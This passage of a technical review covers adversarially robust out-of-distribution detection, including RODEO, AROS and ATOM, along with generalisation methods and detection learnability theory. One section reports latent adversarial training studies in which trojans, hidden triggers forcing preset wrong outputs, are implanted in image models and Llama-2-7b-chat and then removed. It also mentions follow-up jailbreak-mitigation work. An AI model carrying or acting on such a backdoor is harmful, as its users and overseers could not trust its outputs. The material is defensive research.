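The starting image keeps the outlier close in style to the familiar data, and the text changes its content. The diffusion model was trained on 67 million images, so RODEO, like Dream-OOD, uses outside knowledge.

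To test whether distance matters, Mirzaei and colleagues retrained ALOE and ATD, changing only the outliers. They replaced TinyImageNet photographs with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise, all of which look less like CIFAR-10. Both methods became notably worse at detecting CIFAR-100 images, especially under attack.

They then kept RODEO's training procedure and changed only the source of its outliers. In each test, one class counted as familiar and the others as outliers. The table gives AUROC in per cent, first without an attack and then with an attack on both groups. The attack budget was 8/255 for the small images and 2/255 for the medical ones.

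| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head CT scans | Covid-19 chest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 40.7 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 62.7 / 23.4 |
| FITYMI (diffusion model of the familiar data, stopped early) | 29.5 / 15.5 | 76.0 / 51.1 | 63.7 / 6.9 | 42.7 / 12.4 |
| Dream-OOD | 58.2 / 24.7 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 69.9 / 1.2 | 44.1 / 0.1 |
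| RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 79.6 / 58.3 |

For CIFAR-10, using real ImageNet photographs as outliers worked almost as well as using RODEO's generated images. For digits, the same photographs still gave good detection without an attack, but AUROC fell to 42.8% under attack. So outliers that are very different from the training data can be adequate without an attack and still leave the detector vulnerable to one.

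Making outliers close to the familiar images was not enough on its own either. FITYMI trains a diffusion model on the familiar images and stops early, so the model generates imperfect imitations of them. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on these imitations scored below chance even without an attack. The outlier sources also differ in variety and image quality, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of distance. On industrial parts, RODEO scored only 61.5% before an attack and 14.9% after.

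Mirzaei and colleagues also prove a result about distance for a simple case. Familiar data, test outliers and training outliers each follow a Gaussian with the same spread, centred at 0, a and a′. The best robust classifier then puts its threshold halfway to a′. Suppose all three centres lie on a line, the test outliers are centred at 4, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. The error rates are:

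| Centre of training outliers | Threshold | Outliers missed, no attack | Outliers missed under attack | Familiar inputs rejected under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 4 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |

The theorem applies when the training outliers are at least as far away as the test outliers. In that range, total error under attack grows as the training outliers move farther away. The theorem doesn't cover the first row, where the training outliers are too close and the detector rejects many familiar inputs. In this example, the best training outliers are exactly as far away as the test outliers, but nobody knows that distance in advance.

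The direction of the training outliers from the data matters as well as their distance. If they all lie on one side, a detector with a single straight boundary misses every outlier on the opposite side. This weakness is another form of the coverage problem that Vernekar and colleagues found in GAN outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues show that spreading the training outliers evenly over a sphere around the data removes it, provided that each group is very compact.

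In RODEO, well-placed generated outliers made adversarial training more effective but did not protect the detector without it. The most direct evidence compares training on the same generated images with and without perturbation. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, training without perturbation gave an AUROC of 83.0% without an attack and 0.0% with one. Training on perturbed images changed these figures to 75.6% and 37.8%. For single classes of CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC under attack from 0.0% to 70.2%.

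### Returning perturbed embeddings to their place

AROS, the method of Mirzaei and Mathis, is designed to cancel a perturbation inside the network. It trains a classifier on perturbed familiar images, keeps the classifier's embeddings, and then samples unlikely embeddings as pseudo-outliers, much as VOS does. At the default setting, a sample must be less likely than about 99.9% of the training embeddings.

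Familiar and artificial embeddings then pass through a neural ordinary differential equation. This is a layer that moves an embedding z continuously for a fixed time, following a learned function h:

dz/dt = h(z)

A point where h is zero is an equilibrium, because an embedding there stays put. It is stable, in the sense AROS aims for, if an embedding that starts nearby moves back towards it. For example, h(z) = z − z³ has stable equilibria at 1 and −1. If 1 represents familiar inputs and −1 represents outliers, an attack that moves a familiar embedding from 0.8 to 0.3 has no effect, because the layer carries the embedding back to about 1. If the attack moves it to −0.1 instead, the layer carries it to about −1, which makes the error worse. Stability therefore protects only against perturbations that don't move an embedding across the boundary between the two regions, which is at 0 in this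 example.

In several dimensions, stability depends on the matrix J, which holds the derivatives of h. An equilibrium is stable if every diagonal entry of J is negative and larger in size than the other entries in its row combined. AROS encourages this with the following loss:

stability loss = classification loss + γ₁ · ‖h(z)‖ + γ₂ · exp( Σ J_ii ) + γ₃ · exp( Σ ( −|J_ii| + Σ over j ≠ i of |J_ij| ) )

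The classification loss separates familiar embeddings from artificial ones. The γ₁ term places embeddings near equilibria, the γ₂ term is meant to make the diagonal of J negative, and the γ₃ term makes the diagonal outweigh the off-diagonal entries. However, the paper prints a minus sign inside the γ₂ term, which would push the diagonal upwards. Anyone reimplementing AROS may want to check the sign in the released code.

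A final layer with perpendicular weight vectors helps keep the familiar and unfamiliar equilibria apart. This does not guarantee that a perturbation of 8/255 will fail to fool the detector, because the loss only encourages stability at the training embeddings, and the perturbation passes through the classifier's layers before it reaches the stable layer.

The ablation shows which parts matter. AUROC was as follows, in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers:

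| Version of AROS | No attack | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification loss instead of the stability loss | 81.4 | 17.6 |
| Embeddings from an ordinary classifier | 90.1 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6 | 67.3 |
| Random Gaussian noise as outliers | 85.3 | 76.5 |
| Full AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 |
| Full AROS with real food photographs added | 90.4 | 81.6 |

The stability loss accounts for 62 points of AUROC under attack, while careful placement of the outliers accounts for fewer than four. Very poor placement can still do harm. When Mirzaei and Mathis loosened the threshold so far that half of the familiar embeddings would have counted as outliers, AUROC under attack fell to 53.0%.

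A detector can have some protection without outliers. SODEF, an earlier classifier with a similar stability loss, had an AUROC of 65.3% under attack when combined with OpenMax.

### Clean and attacked results side by side

Mirzaei and Mathis compared detectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using each in turn as the familiar data and the other as the outliers. The attacks covered both groups, with a budget of 8/255. PGD ran for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points, and Adaptive AutoAttack adjusted its search to each detector. AUROC, in per cent:

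| Familiar data | Detector | Training outliers | No attack | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VOS | Unlikely embeddings | 87.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | Real images | 78.8 | 16.1 | 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | GAN embeddings and real images | 82.0 | 37.1 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | RODEO | Diffusion images | 75.6 | 37.8 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AROS | Unlikely embeddings | 88.2 | 80.1 | 76.4 |
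| CIFAR-100 | VOS | Unlikely embeddings | 71.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | Real images | 43.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATD | GAN embeddings and real images | 57.5 | 12.1 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | RODEO | Diffusion images | 61.5 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | AROS | Unlikely embeddings | 74.3 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

VOS and AROS choose their outliers by nearly the same rule and perform about equally well without an attack. Under attack, AROS scores about 76 points higher on CIFAR-10, which is strong evidence that the protection comes from the rest of its training.

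A drop of only eight points under such a strong attack is surprising. AROS still reached 78.9% under AutoAttack, which includes a search that uses no gradients. This is evidence against the explanation that the stable layer merely hides the gradients PGD needs. With a much smaller ResNet-18, AROS still had an AUROC of 74.4% under PGD, so the size of the network doesn't explain the result either.

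AROS's lead is less certain on easier outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the AROS paper reports that RODEO's AUROCs under attack are 63.1% and 65.6% on two collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN, just below AROS's 68.1% and 67.9%. The RODEO paper reports 83.1% and 75.6% for the same tests, although the two papers give identical figures for RODEO without an attack. If the RODEO paper's figures are correct, RODEO beats AROS on both collections. The AROS paper also lists the same LSUN and iSUN results for ATD under CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whereas the RODEO paper reports much lower results for CIFAR-100.

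The averages in the RODEO paper also need correcting, because RODEO's average includes the hardest test set and ATD's does not. Over the same nine test sets, the AUROC under attack is 69.5% for RODEO and 64.9% for ATD on CIFAR-10, and 64.7% for RODEO and 49.0% for ATD on CIFAR-100. RODEO's advantage is therefore larger than its paper suggests. The three papers share authors, so they are not independent checks on one another.

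Robust training is slow. On one graphics card, AROS took about 30 hours to train on CIFAR-10 and 430 hours on ImageNet. AROS also still makes many errors. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 45.2% of attacked CIFAR-100 images and 39.3% of unaltered ones. An attacker who can choose the outlier could try a few natural images until the detector accepts one. Tests with a fixed perturbation budget don't measure this kind of attack.

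### What this means for GOLD and the sampling rules

None of these three papers tests GOLD, NPOS or BOOD under attack. In their tests, VOS failed almost completely, and Dream-OOD's images, used as training data for RODEO's classifier, gave weak protection even with adversarial training.

GOLD does not train its network on perturbed inputs. Like ATD, it adds its generated embeddings after the encoder, so they don't directly train the encoder to handle altered nodes. The image results therefore give no reason to expect GOLD to resist an attack, but they can't settle the question for graphs, where an attacker would change features or edges instead of pixels.

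Edges seem to be the easier target. GOLD smooths energies along them, so an unfamiliar node with familiar neighbours can be mistaken for a familiar one. On a network like Twitch, an unfamiliar account might exploit this just by linking itself to many familiar users.

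## Does training on generated samples keep predictions accurate under shift?

Detection methods label their generated samples as outliers, whereas methods for OOD generalisation give each generated sample the class of the training example it came from. For example, if a program turns a photographed digit 3 into a sketch, a classifier trained for generalisation should classify the sketch as a 3, while one trained with the sketch as a pseudo-outlier should reject it.

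A classifier can't learn both to label a sketch of a 3 correctly and to treat the same sketch as an outlier. With ten digit classes, the classification loss is lowest when the 3 gets a probability of 1, while the outlier exposure loss is lowest when every digit gets 0.1. Minimising the classification loss plus 0.5 times the outlier exposure loss gives the 3 a probability of 0.70 and every other digit 0.03, so neither loss reaches its minimum.

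An energy loss avoids this clash mathematically, but the clash remains when the detector is used. Energy depends on the overall height of the logits, so a network could rank the 3 first and still give the sketch a high energy. The detector would then reject the sketch, and the correct answer would go unused.

### The worst distribution within reach

Ordinary adversarial training limits how far each input may move. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limit how far the training distribution P₀ may move as a whole:

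min over θ of [ max over distributions P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of the average loss under P ]

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other by shifting probability from point to point. If movement is measured as squared distance, a limit of ρ = 1 allows every image to move a distance of 1, or a quarter of them to move a distance of 2. The new distribution can contain inputs that never occur in the training data.

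Searching over all such distributions is intractable for a neural network, so Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a price γ:

min over θ of the average over (x₀, y) of [ max over x of loss(x, y; θ) − γ · c(x, x₀) ]

Here c measures how far x is from x₀, and each example has its own maximisation. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough, the function to maximise has a single peak, which gradient ascent finds quickly. The worst average loss within a budget of ρ is also guaranteed to be at most γρ plus the penalised average, on the data used to compute that penalised average. With γ = 2, ρ = 0.1 and a penalised average of 0.5, the bound is 0.7.

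The efficient search requires smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. It covers only small to moderate shifts, and turning photographs into sketches changes the pixels far more than that.

In *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) measure how far a generated sample is from its original as half the squared distance between their embeddings. Colouring a greyscale digit changes many pixels but should hardly change its embedding, so it counts as a small change. Changing the label counts as an infinite one, which keeps every generated sample in its original class.

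The two-feature classifier from the discussion of PGD can illustrate the effect of γ if we use its features as the embedding. The example at (0.6, 0.4) belongs to class A, and the classifier gives A a probability of 0.69. With γ = 5, the maximisation moves the example to (0.44, 0.48), where the probability of A is 0.60. With γ = 3, it moves the example to (0.26, 0.57), where the probability of A is 0.49 and the classifier chooses B. Training uses the label A for both generated points.

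The full algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. Train the network for a number of steps on the current dataset, 100 for digits and 500 for street scenes.
2. Take a sample of images and move each one by gradient ascent on the penalised loss, for 15 or 50 steps.
3. Add the new images to the dataset with their old labels.
4. After K rounds, train on the whole collection.

GOLD also alternates, but in the method discussed here the gradient of the classifier's loss shapes the samples. The infinite cost prevents the algorithm from relabelling a sample, but nothing checks that the image still matches its label. If the network hasn't yet learned to distinguish a 3 from an 8, an image of a 3 could come to look like an 8 while its embedding stayed near the original's.

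### Digits and street scenes

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 handwritten digits and tested on four other collections. They tried 11 values of γ and one to four rounds. Accuracy, in per cent:

| Test digits | Ordinary training | Four rounds, γ = 1 | Range over all 44 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 28.3 | 33.5 | 28.4–34.6 |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds (MNIST-M) | 54.8 | 58.4 | 53.9–60.1 |
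| Synthetic digits | 40.6 | 44.1 | 40.5–45.0 |
| Handwritten postal digits (USPS) | 78.9 | 76.8 | 75.8–78.8 |

The gains are small, and the network still misreads about two-thirds of the house numbers. On the postal digits, which closely resemble the training digits, no setting beat ordinary training. The team attributes this to the search, which targets difficult, distant samples and never explores the area close to the training data.

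γ mattered surprisingly little, even though it ranged from 0.000001 to 10,000. The fixed number of gradient steps may limit the samples' movement more than the penalty does, at least when γ is small.

Since nobody knows the size of a future shift, Volpi and colleagues also trained several models with different values of γ and used the most confident one for each test image. This helped on the more distant collections, but it relies on softmax confidence, which can be high on unfamiliar images even when the answer is wrong.

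The paper also compares its method with ADDA, which adapts a network using unlabelled images from the target dataset. ADDA was clearly better on the postal digits and slightly better on MNIST-M. On the synthetic digits, the generated samples worked better than ADDA, even though they contained no information about the target dataset.

In the second test, networks assigned a class to every pixel of simulated street scenes. They were scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Each network was trained on one place in one condition, such as a highway in fog, and was tested on two other places in five conditions each.

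Averaged over those ten tests, mIoU rose for at least eight of the ten training sets. The largest gain was for highway scenes at night, from 13.1% to 21.8%. Volpi and colleagues attribute the gains for night scenes to the generated samples reducing the ordinary network's strong bias towards dark images. mIoU fell from 20.2% to 17.9% for spring scenes in a city resembling New York.

### A formula in place of samples

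The word "implicit" has another meaning in Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), *Boosting Model Resilience via Implicit Adversarial Data Augmentation*. Their method, IADA, trains as if it had made infinitely many perturbed copies of each embedding, without making any. The imagined copies of an embedding h from class y follow a Gaussian centred on h + δ, with:

δ = ε · sign( gradient of the loss with respect to h )

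A positive ε makes the copies harder to classify and a negative one makes them easier. The copies spread around this centre in proportion to the class's covariance Σ_y, scaled by α. Their average loss has no simple formula, but it has an upper bound that does. IADA's loss, which builds on this bound, is −log of the softmax probability of class y, computed from these adjusted logits:

adjusted logit for class j = w_j · (h + δ) + b_j + α · ρ_j + β · log π_j

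ρ_j = ½ · (w_j − w_y) · Σ_y · (w_j − w_y)ᵀ

Here w_j and b_j are the final layer's weights and bias for class j, and π_j is that class's share of the training data. The term ρ_j is 0 for the correct class y and grows with the spread of the copies in the direction that separates class j from class y. To help with rare classes, Zhou and colleagues added the β term instead of weighting each class. This term doesn't come from the bound.

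In a three-class example, the logits are (4, 0, 0), the first class is correct, ε is 0 and all classes are equally common. If ρ is 2 for both wrong classes and α is 0.5, the adjusted logits are (4, 1, 1), and the loss rises from 0.04 to 0.09. The network can lower the loss again by widening the gap between the classes, as it would have to do for real scattered copies.

IADA is "implicit" because it uses a formula in place of generated samples, whereas GOLD generates them. IADA is also less adversarial than its name suggests, because a small second network uses 15 measures, such as an example's loss, to choose its ε, and this network learns to make the classifier more accurate on a small, clean and balanced dataset.

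That dataset matters for the results. In one ImageNet test, some attributes, such as backgrounds, were common in training but not in the test, or the reverse. Accuracy was 41.7% with ordinary training and 52.5% with IADA. MetaSAug, an earlier method that also learns from a balanced dataset, reached 47.6%. The balanced images came from groups of similar pictures within each class, so they contained information about the shift that ordinary training lacked.

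Zhou and colleagues also measured accuracy on the group predicted least accurately in each of four datasets. One dataset shows birds against land or water backgrounds, with few landbirds against water. IADA's worst-group accuracy on it was 92.5%, compared with 90.6% for the best earlier method, and its lead on the other three datasets was 1.9 to 2.6 points. These groups appear in training, but rarely, so the tests are milder than a change to an unseen style.

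### From perturbations to ordinary corruptions

A network trained against tiny perturbations might also cope better with blur or a change in brightness. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, tested such networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with ordinary corruptions. Their own method, Generalist-T, trains three networks of the same design, one on clean images and one each against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, and regularly averages their weights. Accuracy for a ResNet-18, in per cent, with corruptions at the highest level:

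| Training | Clean images | ℓ∞ attack | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial | 84.3 | 44.4 | 75.2 |
| FAT (milder perturbations) | 87.7 | 43.1 | 75.9 |
| RMC (several kinds of perturbation) | 82.0 | 48.3 | 53.9 |
| MSD (several kinds of perturbation) | 82.9 | 46.1 | 45.8 |
| Generalist-T | 88.0 | 43.2 | 77.8 |

Resistance to attack was a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted images. RMC resisted the attack best but was more than 20 points less accurate than plain adversarial training on those images. An evaluation error may explain some of that gap. MSD also scored only 48.0% on a companion set of much milder changes, where it reached 85.8% with a larger network.

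The other methods were mostly 9 to 12 points less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones. Generalist-T's advantage may therefore come largely from being more accurate in general. The comparison also doesn't include a network with standard training, so it ranks kinds of adversarial training without showing that any of them helps against corruption.

### Mixing the frequencies of network traffic

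In *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, Yan, Lang and Li (2026) measure accuracy both under shift and on ID data. They start from the problem that network traffic datasets contain shortcuts. In one widely used dataset, looking for three consecutive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes finds 88.6% of the botnet traffic with 93.3% precision, but one lost packet would break this pattern.

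Their method treats each connection as a sequence of packet features, such as lengths. A Fourier transform splits the sequence into low frequencies, which describe its overall trend, and high frequencies, which describe rapid changes. The method then combines the low frequencies of one sequence with the high frequencies of another from the same class.

For example, suppose one connection has packet lengths of (100, 300, 100, 300), which average 200, and another has (500, 400, 500, 400), which alternate between 50 above and 50 below their average. Combining the first average with the second alternation gives (250, 150, 250, 150). If both connections were malicious, the new one is also labeled malicious. This assumes the label depends mainly on the trend.

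The full method first makes small random changes to the packets. It applies the transform to short windows because traffic patterns change during a connection. It also takes a weighted average of two sequences from different classes, and of their labels. The method follows a fixed rule and never searches for difficult samples, so it is not adversarial training.

Yan and colleagues tested ten detectors of malicious traffic. "Detector" here means a classifier with two classes, so calling a new malware tool malicious is a correct prediction and not a rejection. The table gives five examples, measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, in per cent:

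| Model | What changed in the test | Shifted data, before | Shifted data, after | ID data, before | ID data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | DNS servers and malware tool | 56.9 | 91.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| TMWF | Browser and malware tools | 83.2 | 90.6 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| BAPM | Browser-server pairs and malware tools | 67.6 | 81.2 | 99.4 | 92.1 |
| DF | Day, public real-world traffic | 70.6 | 73.9 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
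| SmartDetector | Day, private real-world traffic | 77.4 | 81.6 | 89.8 | 91.9 |

Training on generated samples often improved predictions under shift, sometimes by a lot, but the gains were usually smaller on real-world traffic than on traffic from controlled environments. On in-distribution data, many models lost less than three points and some improved, but BAPM lost seven in one test.

Augmentation also increased false alarms in the controlled tests. For BAPM in the third row, the share of harmless connections flagged as malicious rose from 0.08% to 2.38%, or from 800 to 23,800 per million. A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms, but it also shrinks the advantage of augmentation. On one controlled dataset, when the Transformer could flag no more than about 0.5% of harmless connections, it found slightly less malicious traffic with augmentation than without it.

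Yan and colleagues compare the losses on ID data to the loss of clean accuracy in adversarial training, and suggest that some mixed samples act like adversarial ones. They also expect some protection against attackers who disguise their traffic, but didn't test this. The method has little to mix in connections shorter than about six packets, and it may not help when the trend itself changes.

### Perturbing hidden activations

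All these methods assume a kind of change that leaves the label valid. Latent adversarial training (LAT) aims at failures that developers haven't foreseen. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a later part g, and perturb the activations between them:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

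This is adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal activations instead of its inputs. Like GOLD, it trains on artificial internal representations, but it keeps the correct output y as the target. It perturbs activations because a harmful behaviour may be hard to trigger with any input a developer would try, yet easy to trigger by changing the activations directly. Some perturbed activations correspond to no real input, so training also covers cases that cannot occur.

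The team tested this with trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a preset wrong output. They implanted eight in each model, then trained it further on clean data without the triggers. They compared LAT with training against perturbed inputs and training with random perturbations of the activations. For language models, whose inputs are discrete tokens, the input-based method perturbed the word embeddings instead.

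On ImageNet photographs, LAT gave better trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. Casper and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve of best trade-offs. LAT improved that area 68% more than input perturbations did, both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for trojans triggered by a small patch. The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of an image, and about 1% for a text classifier that recognises descriptions of injuries.

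The team fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7b-chat on two datasets with the same eight trojans. LAT removed the trojans better with one dataset, and perturbing the word embeddings worked better with the other. With some settings, every method made the trojans more persistent. On ImageNet, training against input perturbations left most checkpoints less robust to the 18 other attacks than before, so training against one kind of change can make a network less robust to another.

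LAT is also hard to tune. Its results depend on which layer is perturbed, and the size of a perturbation to hidden activations has no obvious meaning, whereas one can see what a pixel perturbation of up to 8/255 does to an image.

Later work mostly uses a targeted version. As *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets it out, each prompt comes with a harmless and a harmful reply, and the objective is:

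min over θ of the max over δ of [ loss on the harmless reply − loss on the harmful reply ]

The perturbation makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely, and fine-tuning reverses both effects. Two papers from July 2026 build on latent training. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* applies the targeted version to personality statements, using perturbations that push the model to agree with undesirable ones. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* makes latent training more efficient, partly by computing attacks on a reduced model that keeps only the most important neurons.

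The targeted version meets only part of the original aim, because developers have to know what kind of failure to expect. They need examples of the bad replies, though they still don't need the prompts that would trigger a failure.

### What a detection score leaves open

Detection measures don't depend on the predicted class. Logits of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0) have the same energy, −4.04, but lead to different predictions. Two networks could therefore have the same AUROC on a set of sketches while one classified every sketch correctly and the other none.

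A good detector can still make a system's answers more accurate by withholding some of them. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of 800 familiar inputs and 50% of 200 shifted ones, for an overall accuracy of 86%. If a detector rejects 5% of the familiar inputs and 90% of the shifted ones, regardless of whether the classifier is right, accuracy on the remaining 780 is about 94%. The classifier hasn't improved, and 128 of the 220 rejected inputs would have received a correct answer.

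Training for detection can also lower accuracy under shift, as it did for WOODS on corrupted digits. Whether this happens with GOLD is unknown, because its accuracy on shifted nodes is unreported. It did lose some accuracy on the familiar nodes of most graphs.

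## When do generated outliers stand in for real ones?

Training a detector on generated outliers instead of real ones works only if the boundary it learns also rejects real outliers. But a detector can separate familiar data from the generated outliers perfectly and still accept real outliers that fall between the two.

### Why outliers near the data help

In the appendix to their AROS paper, Mirzaei and Mathis use inputs with a single feature to illustrate the problem. In their example, familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, real outliers are spread evenly between 1.1 and 2.1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.1. An attacker can therefore raise a familiar input as high as 1 or lower a real outlier as far as 1, so 1 is the only threshold that withstands every attack.

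If the generated outliers start at 1.5, an attacker can move them no lower than 1.4. Any threshold from 1 to 1.4 then fits the training data, even when training includes attacks. The loosest of these accepts all real outliers between 1.1 and 1.4. Moving the generated outliers inwards removes this freedom:

| Generated outliers start at | Thresholds that fit | Real outliers missed at the loosest threshold | Missed under attack |
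|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 30% | 40% |
| 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 10% | 20% |
| 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.1 | 0% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 1.0 only | 0% | 0% |

Without an attacker, any threshold between 0.9 and 1.1 is perfect, so there is more room for error. This agrees with the RODEO experiments, in which distant training outliers harmed detection most under attack.

Practitioners set the threshold on familiar data after training, so the threshold in this example is better understood as the point where the trained score begins to rise. If the score is the same for every input up to 1.4, no threshold chosen later can separate a real outlier at 1.2 from the familiar inputs.

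Like the Gaussian example in the RODEO paper, this example omits outliers on the other side of the data. It also omits the case where generated outliers are closer to the data than the real ones. If the generated outliers started at 0.8, they would overlap with a ninth of the familiar inputs, and no threshold could separate the two groups.

### Mining real outliers near the boundary

A large collection of real outliers may already contain some that lie close to the familiar data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, search for them during training. The team is the one that developed ALOE, and its new method uses a classifier with one extra class for outliers. Each round has four steps:

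1. Draw 400,000 images at random from 80 Million Tiny Images.
2. Compute the probability that the current classifier gives to the outlier class for each image.
3. Sort the images from the lowest probability to the highest, skip a fraction q of them, and keep the next 100,000.
4. Train on these and the familiar images for one epoch, using PGD to perturb half of the outliers.

The selection changes as the classifier changes, much as GOLD's generated embeddings do, but every outlier is a real photograph. The table compares ATOM with versions that lack one of its two ingredients. It gives FPR95, in per cent, averaged over six test sets:

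| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, outliers attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, outliers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.7 | 99.9 | 49.2 | 100.0 |
| Random outliers, perturbed | 2.7 | 44.3 | 51.5 | 70.3 |
| Mined outliers, not perturbed | 1.9 | 99.9 | 36.9 | 100.0 |
| ATOM | 1.7 | 20.6 | 32.3 | 38.7 |

Mining outliers helped with and without an attack, but mined outliers gave no protection against attacks unless training also perturbed them. These attacks changed only the outliers, so they were milder than an attack that also changes in-distribution inputs.

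ATOM was also more robust to ordinary corruptions, which were not part of its training. The test used 75 corrupted versions of each outlier and kept the one the detector scored as most similar to in-distribution data. On CIFAR-10, ATOM's FPR95 was 25.3%, versus 56.3% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, however, ATOM still accepted 93.2% of the corrupted outliers.

Chen and colleagues use a simple model to explain why mining helps. Familiar data follow a Gaussian in d dimensions, with the same spread σ in every direction, and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. Most familiar points lie about σ√d from the centre. Real outliers lie further out by at least γσ plus an allowance for the attack. The learner has to place the ball's centre accurately enough that its error fits within this margin.

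This takes on the order of d/γ² familiar examples without outliers, but only on the order of d/γ⁴ with outliers that closely surround the data. For d = 10,000 dimensions and γ² = 10, the outliers reduce the number of familiar examples needed from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Very distant outliers don't help place the ball, because even a badly placed ball rejects them. If they make up most of the collection, the useful outliers have little effect. Mining discards the very distant ones by keeping only outliers within a certain range of distances from the estimated centre. The range also has a lower limit, to exclude any familiar data in the collection.

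### Outliers that are too near

The fraction q in ATOM's third step controls how many of the most familiar-looking outliers the method skips. Chen and colleagues varied it for three classifiers. The table gives FPR95 without an attack and then with the outliers attacked, in per cent:

| Fraction skipped | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 / 7.0 | 2.2 / 36.8 | 44.4 / 68.3 |
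| 0.125 | 1.3 / 39.6 | 1.7 / 20.6 | 26.9 / 34.7 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 / 52.4 | 2.3 / 24.9 | 32.4 / 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 / 59.7 | 4.0 / 22.4 | 32.3 / 38.7 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 / 66.2 | 5.4 / 21.9 | 38.6 / 62.7 |

The house-number classifier clearly did best with the nearest outliers. The two CIFAR classifiers did better when training skipped some of these. The team attributes this to near-duplicates of CIFAR pictures in Tiny Images, which training would label as outliers. With outliers from a version of ImageNet that has far fewer near-duplicates, all three classifiers did best when training skipped none. FPR95 on CIFAR-100 without an attack then fell from 32.3% to 15.5%.

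So nearness helps only as long as the label "outlier" is correct. AROS provides a similar test with generated outliers. Raising β, the share of familiar embeddings that its sampling threshold would count as outliers, admits samples from further inside the familiar region. For CIFAR-10, Mirzaei and Mathis report these AUROCs, in per cent, without an attack and then with both groups attacked:

| β | CIFAR-100 as outliers | House numbers as outliers |
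|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88.2 / 80.1 | 93.0 / 86.4 |
| 0.1 | 86.6 / 79.5 | 92.0 / 85.4 |
| 0.25 | 79.4 / 67.5 | 89.0 / 79.5 |
| 0.5 | 65.4 / 53.0 | 77.4 / 62.3 |

Samples too near the training data made the detector worse even at rejecting images of house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10. Raising β from 0.001 to 0.1 also did not help, so this experiment does not support moving the outliers further inwards. But raising β may have moved them too little to matter, since unlikely samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian all lie at nearly the same distance from its centre.

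### What no detector can learn from familiar data alone

How near the outliers should be depends on where the real ones start, and the training data don't contain that information. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a 2022 paper, turn this difficulty into theorems. The learner sees only labelled familiar examples. At test time, a share α of the inputs are outliers, and the detector's error is:

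error = (1 − α) · (error on familiar inputs) + α · (error on outliers)

Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get as close as desired to the lowest error any detector in its class can achieve. This must hold for every permitted pair of familiar and outlier distributions, and the amount of data needed can't depend on the pair.

This definition still covers methods that generate outliers if the generator learns only from the familiar data, as in GOLD, because the generator is then part of the algorithm. The theorems do not apply to methods such as Dream-OOD, which use a model trained on other data and so start with more information.

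If all pairs are permitted, detection is not learnable for any class of detectors that can sometimes accept an input and sometimes reject it, because familiar inputs and outliers can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and outliers evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. If 20% of inputs are outliers, the best detector accepts everything up to 1 and has an error of 10%. If 80% are outliers, that detector's error is 40%, while one that rejects everything above 0.5 has an error of 10%. The familiar examples are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to choose between the two boundaries.

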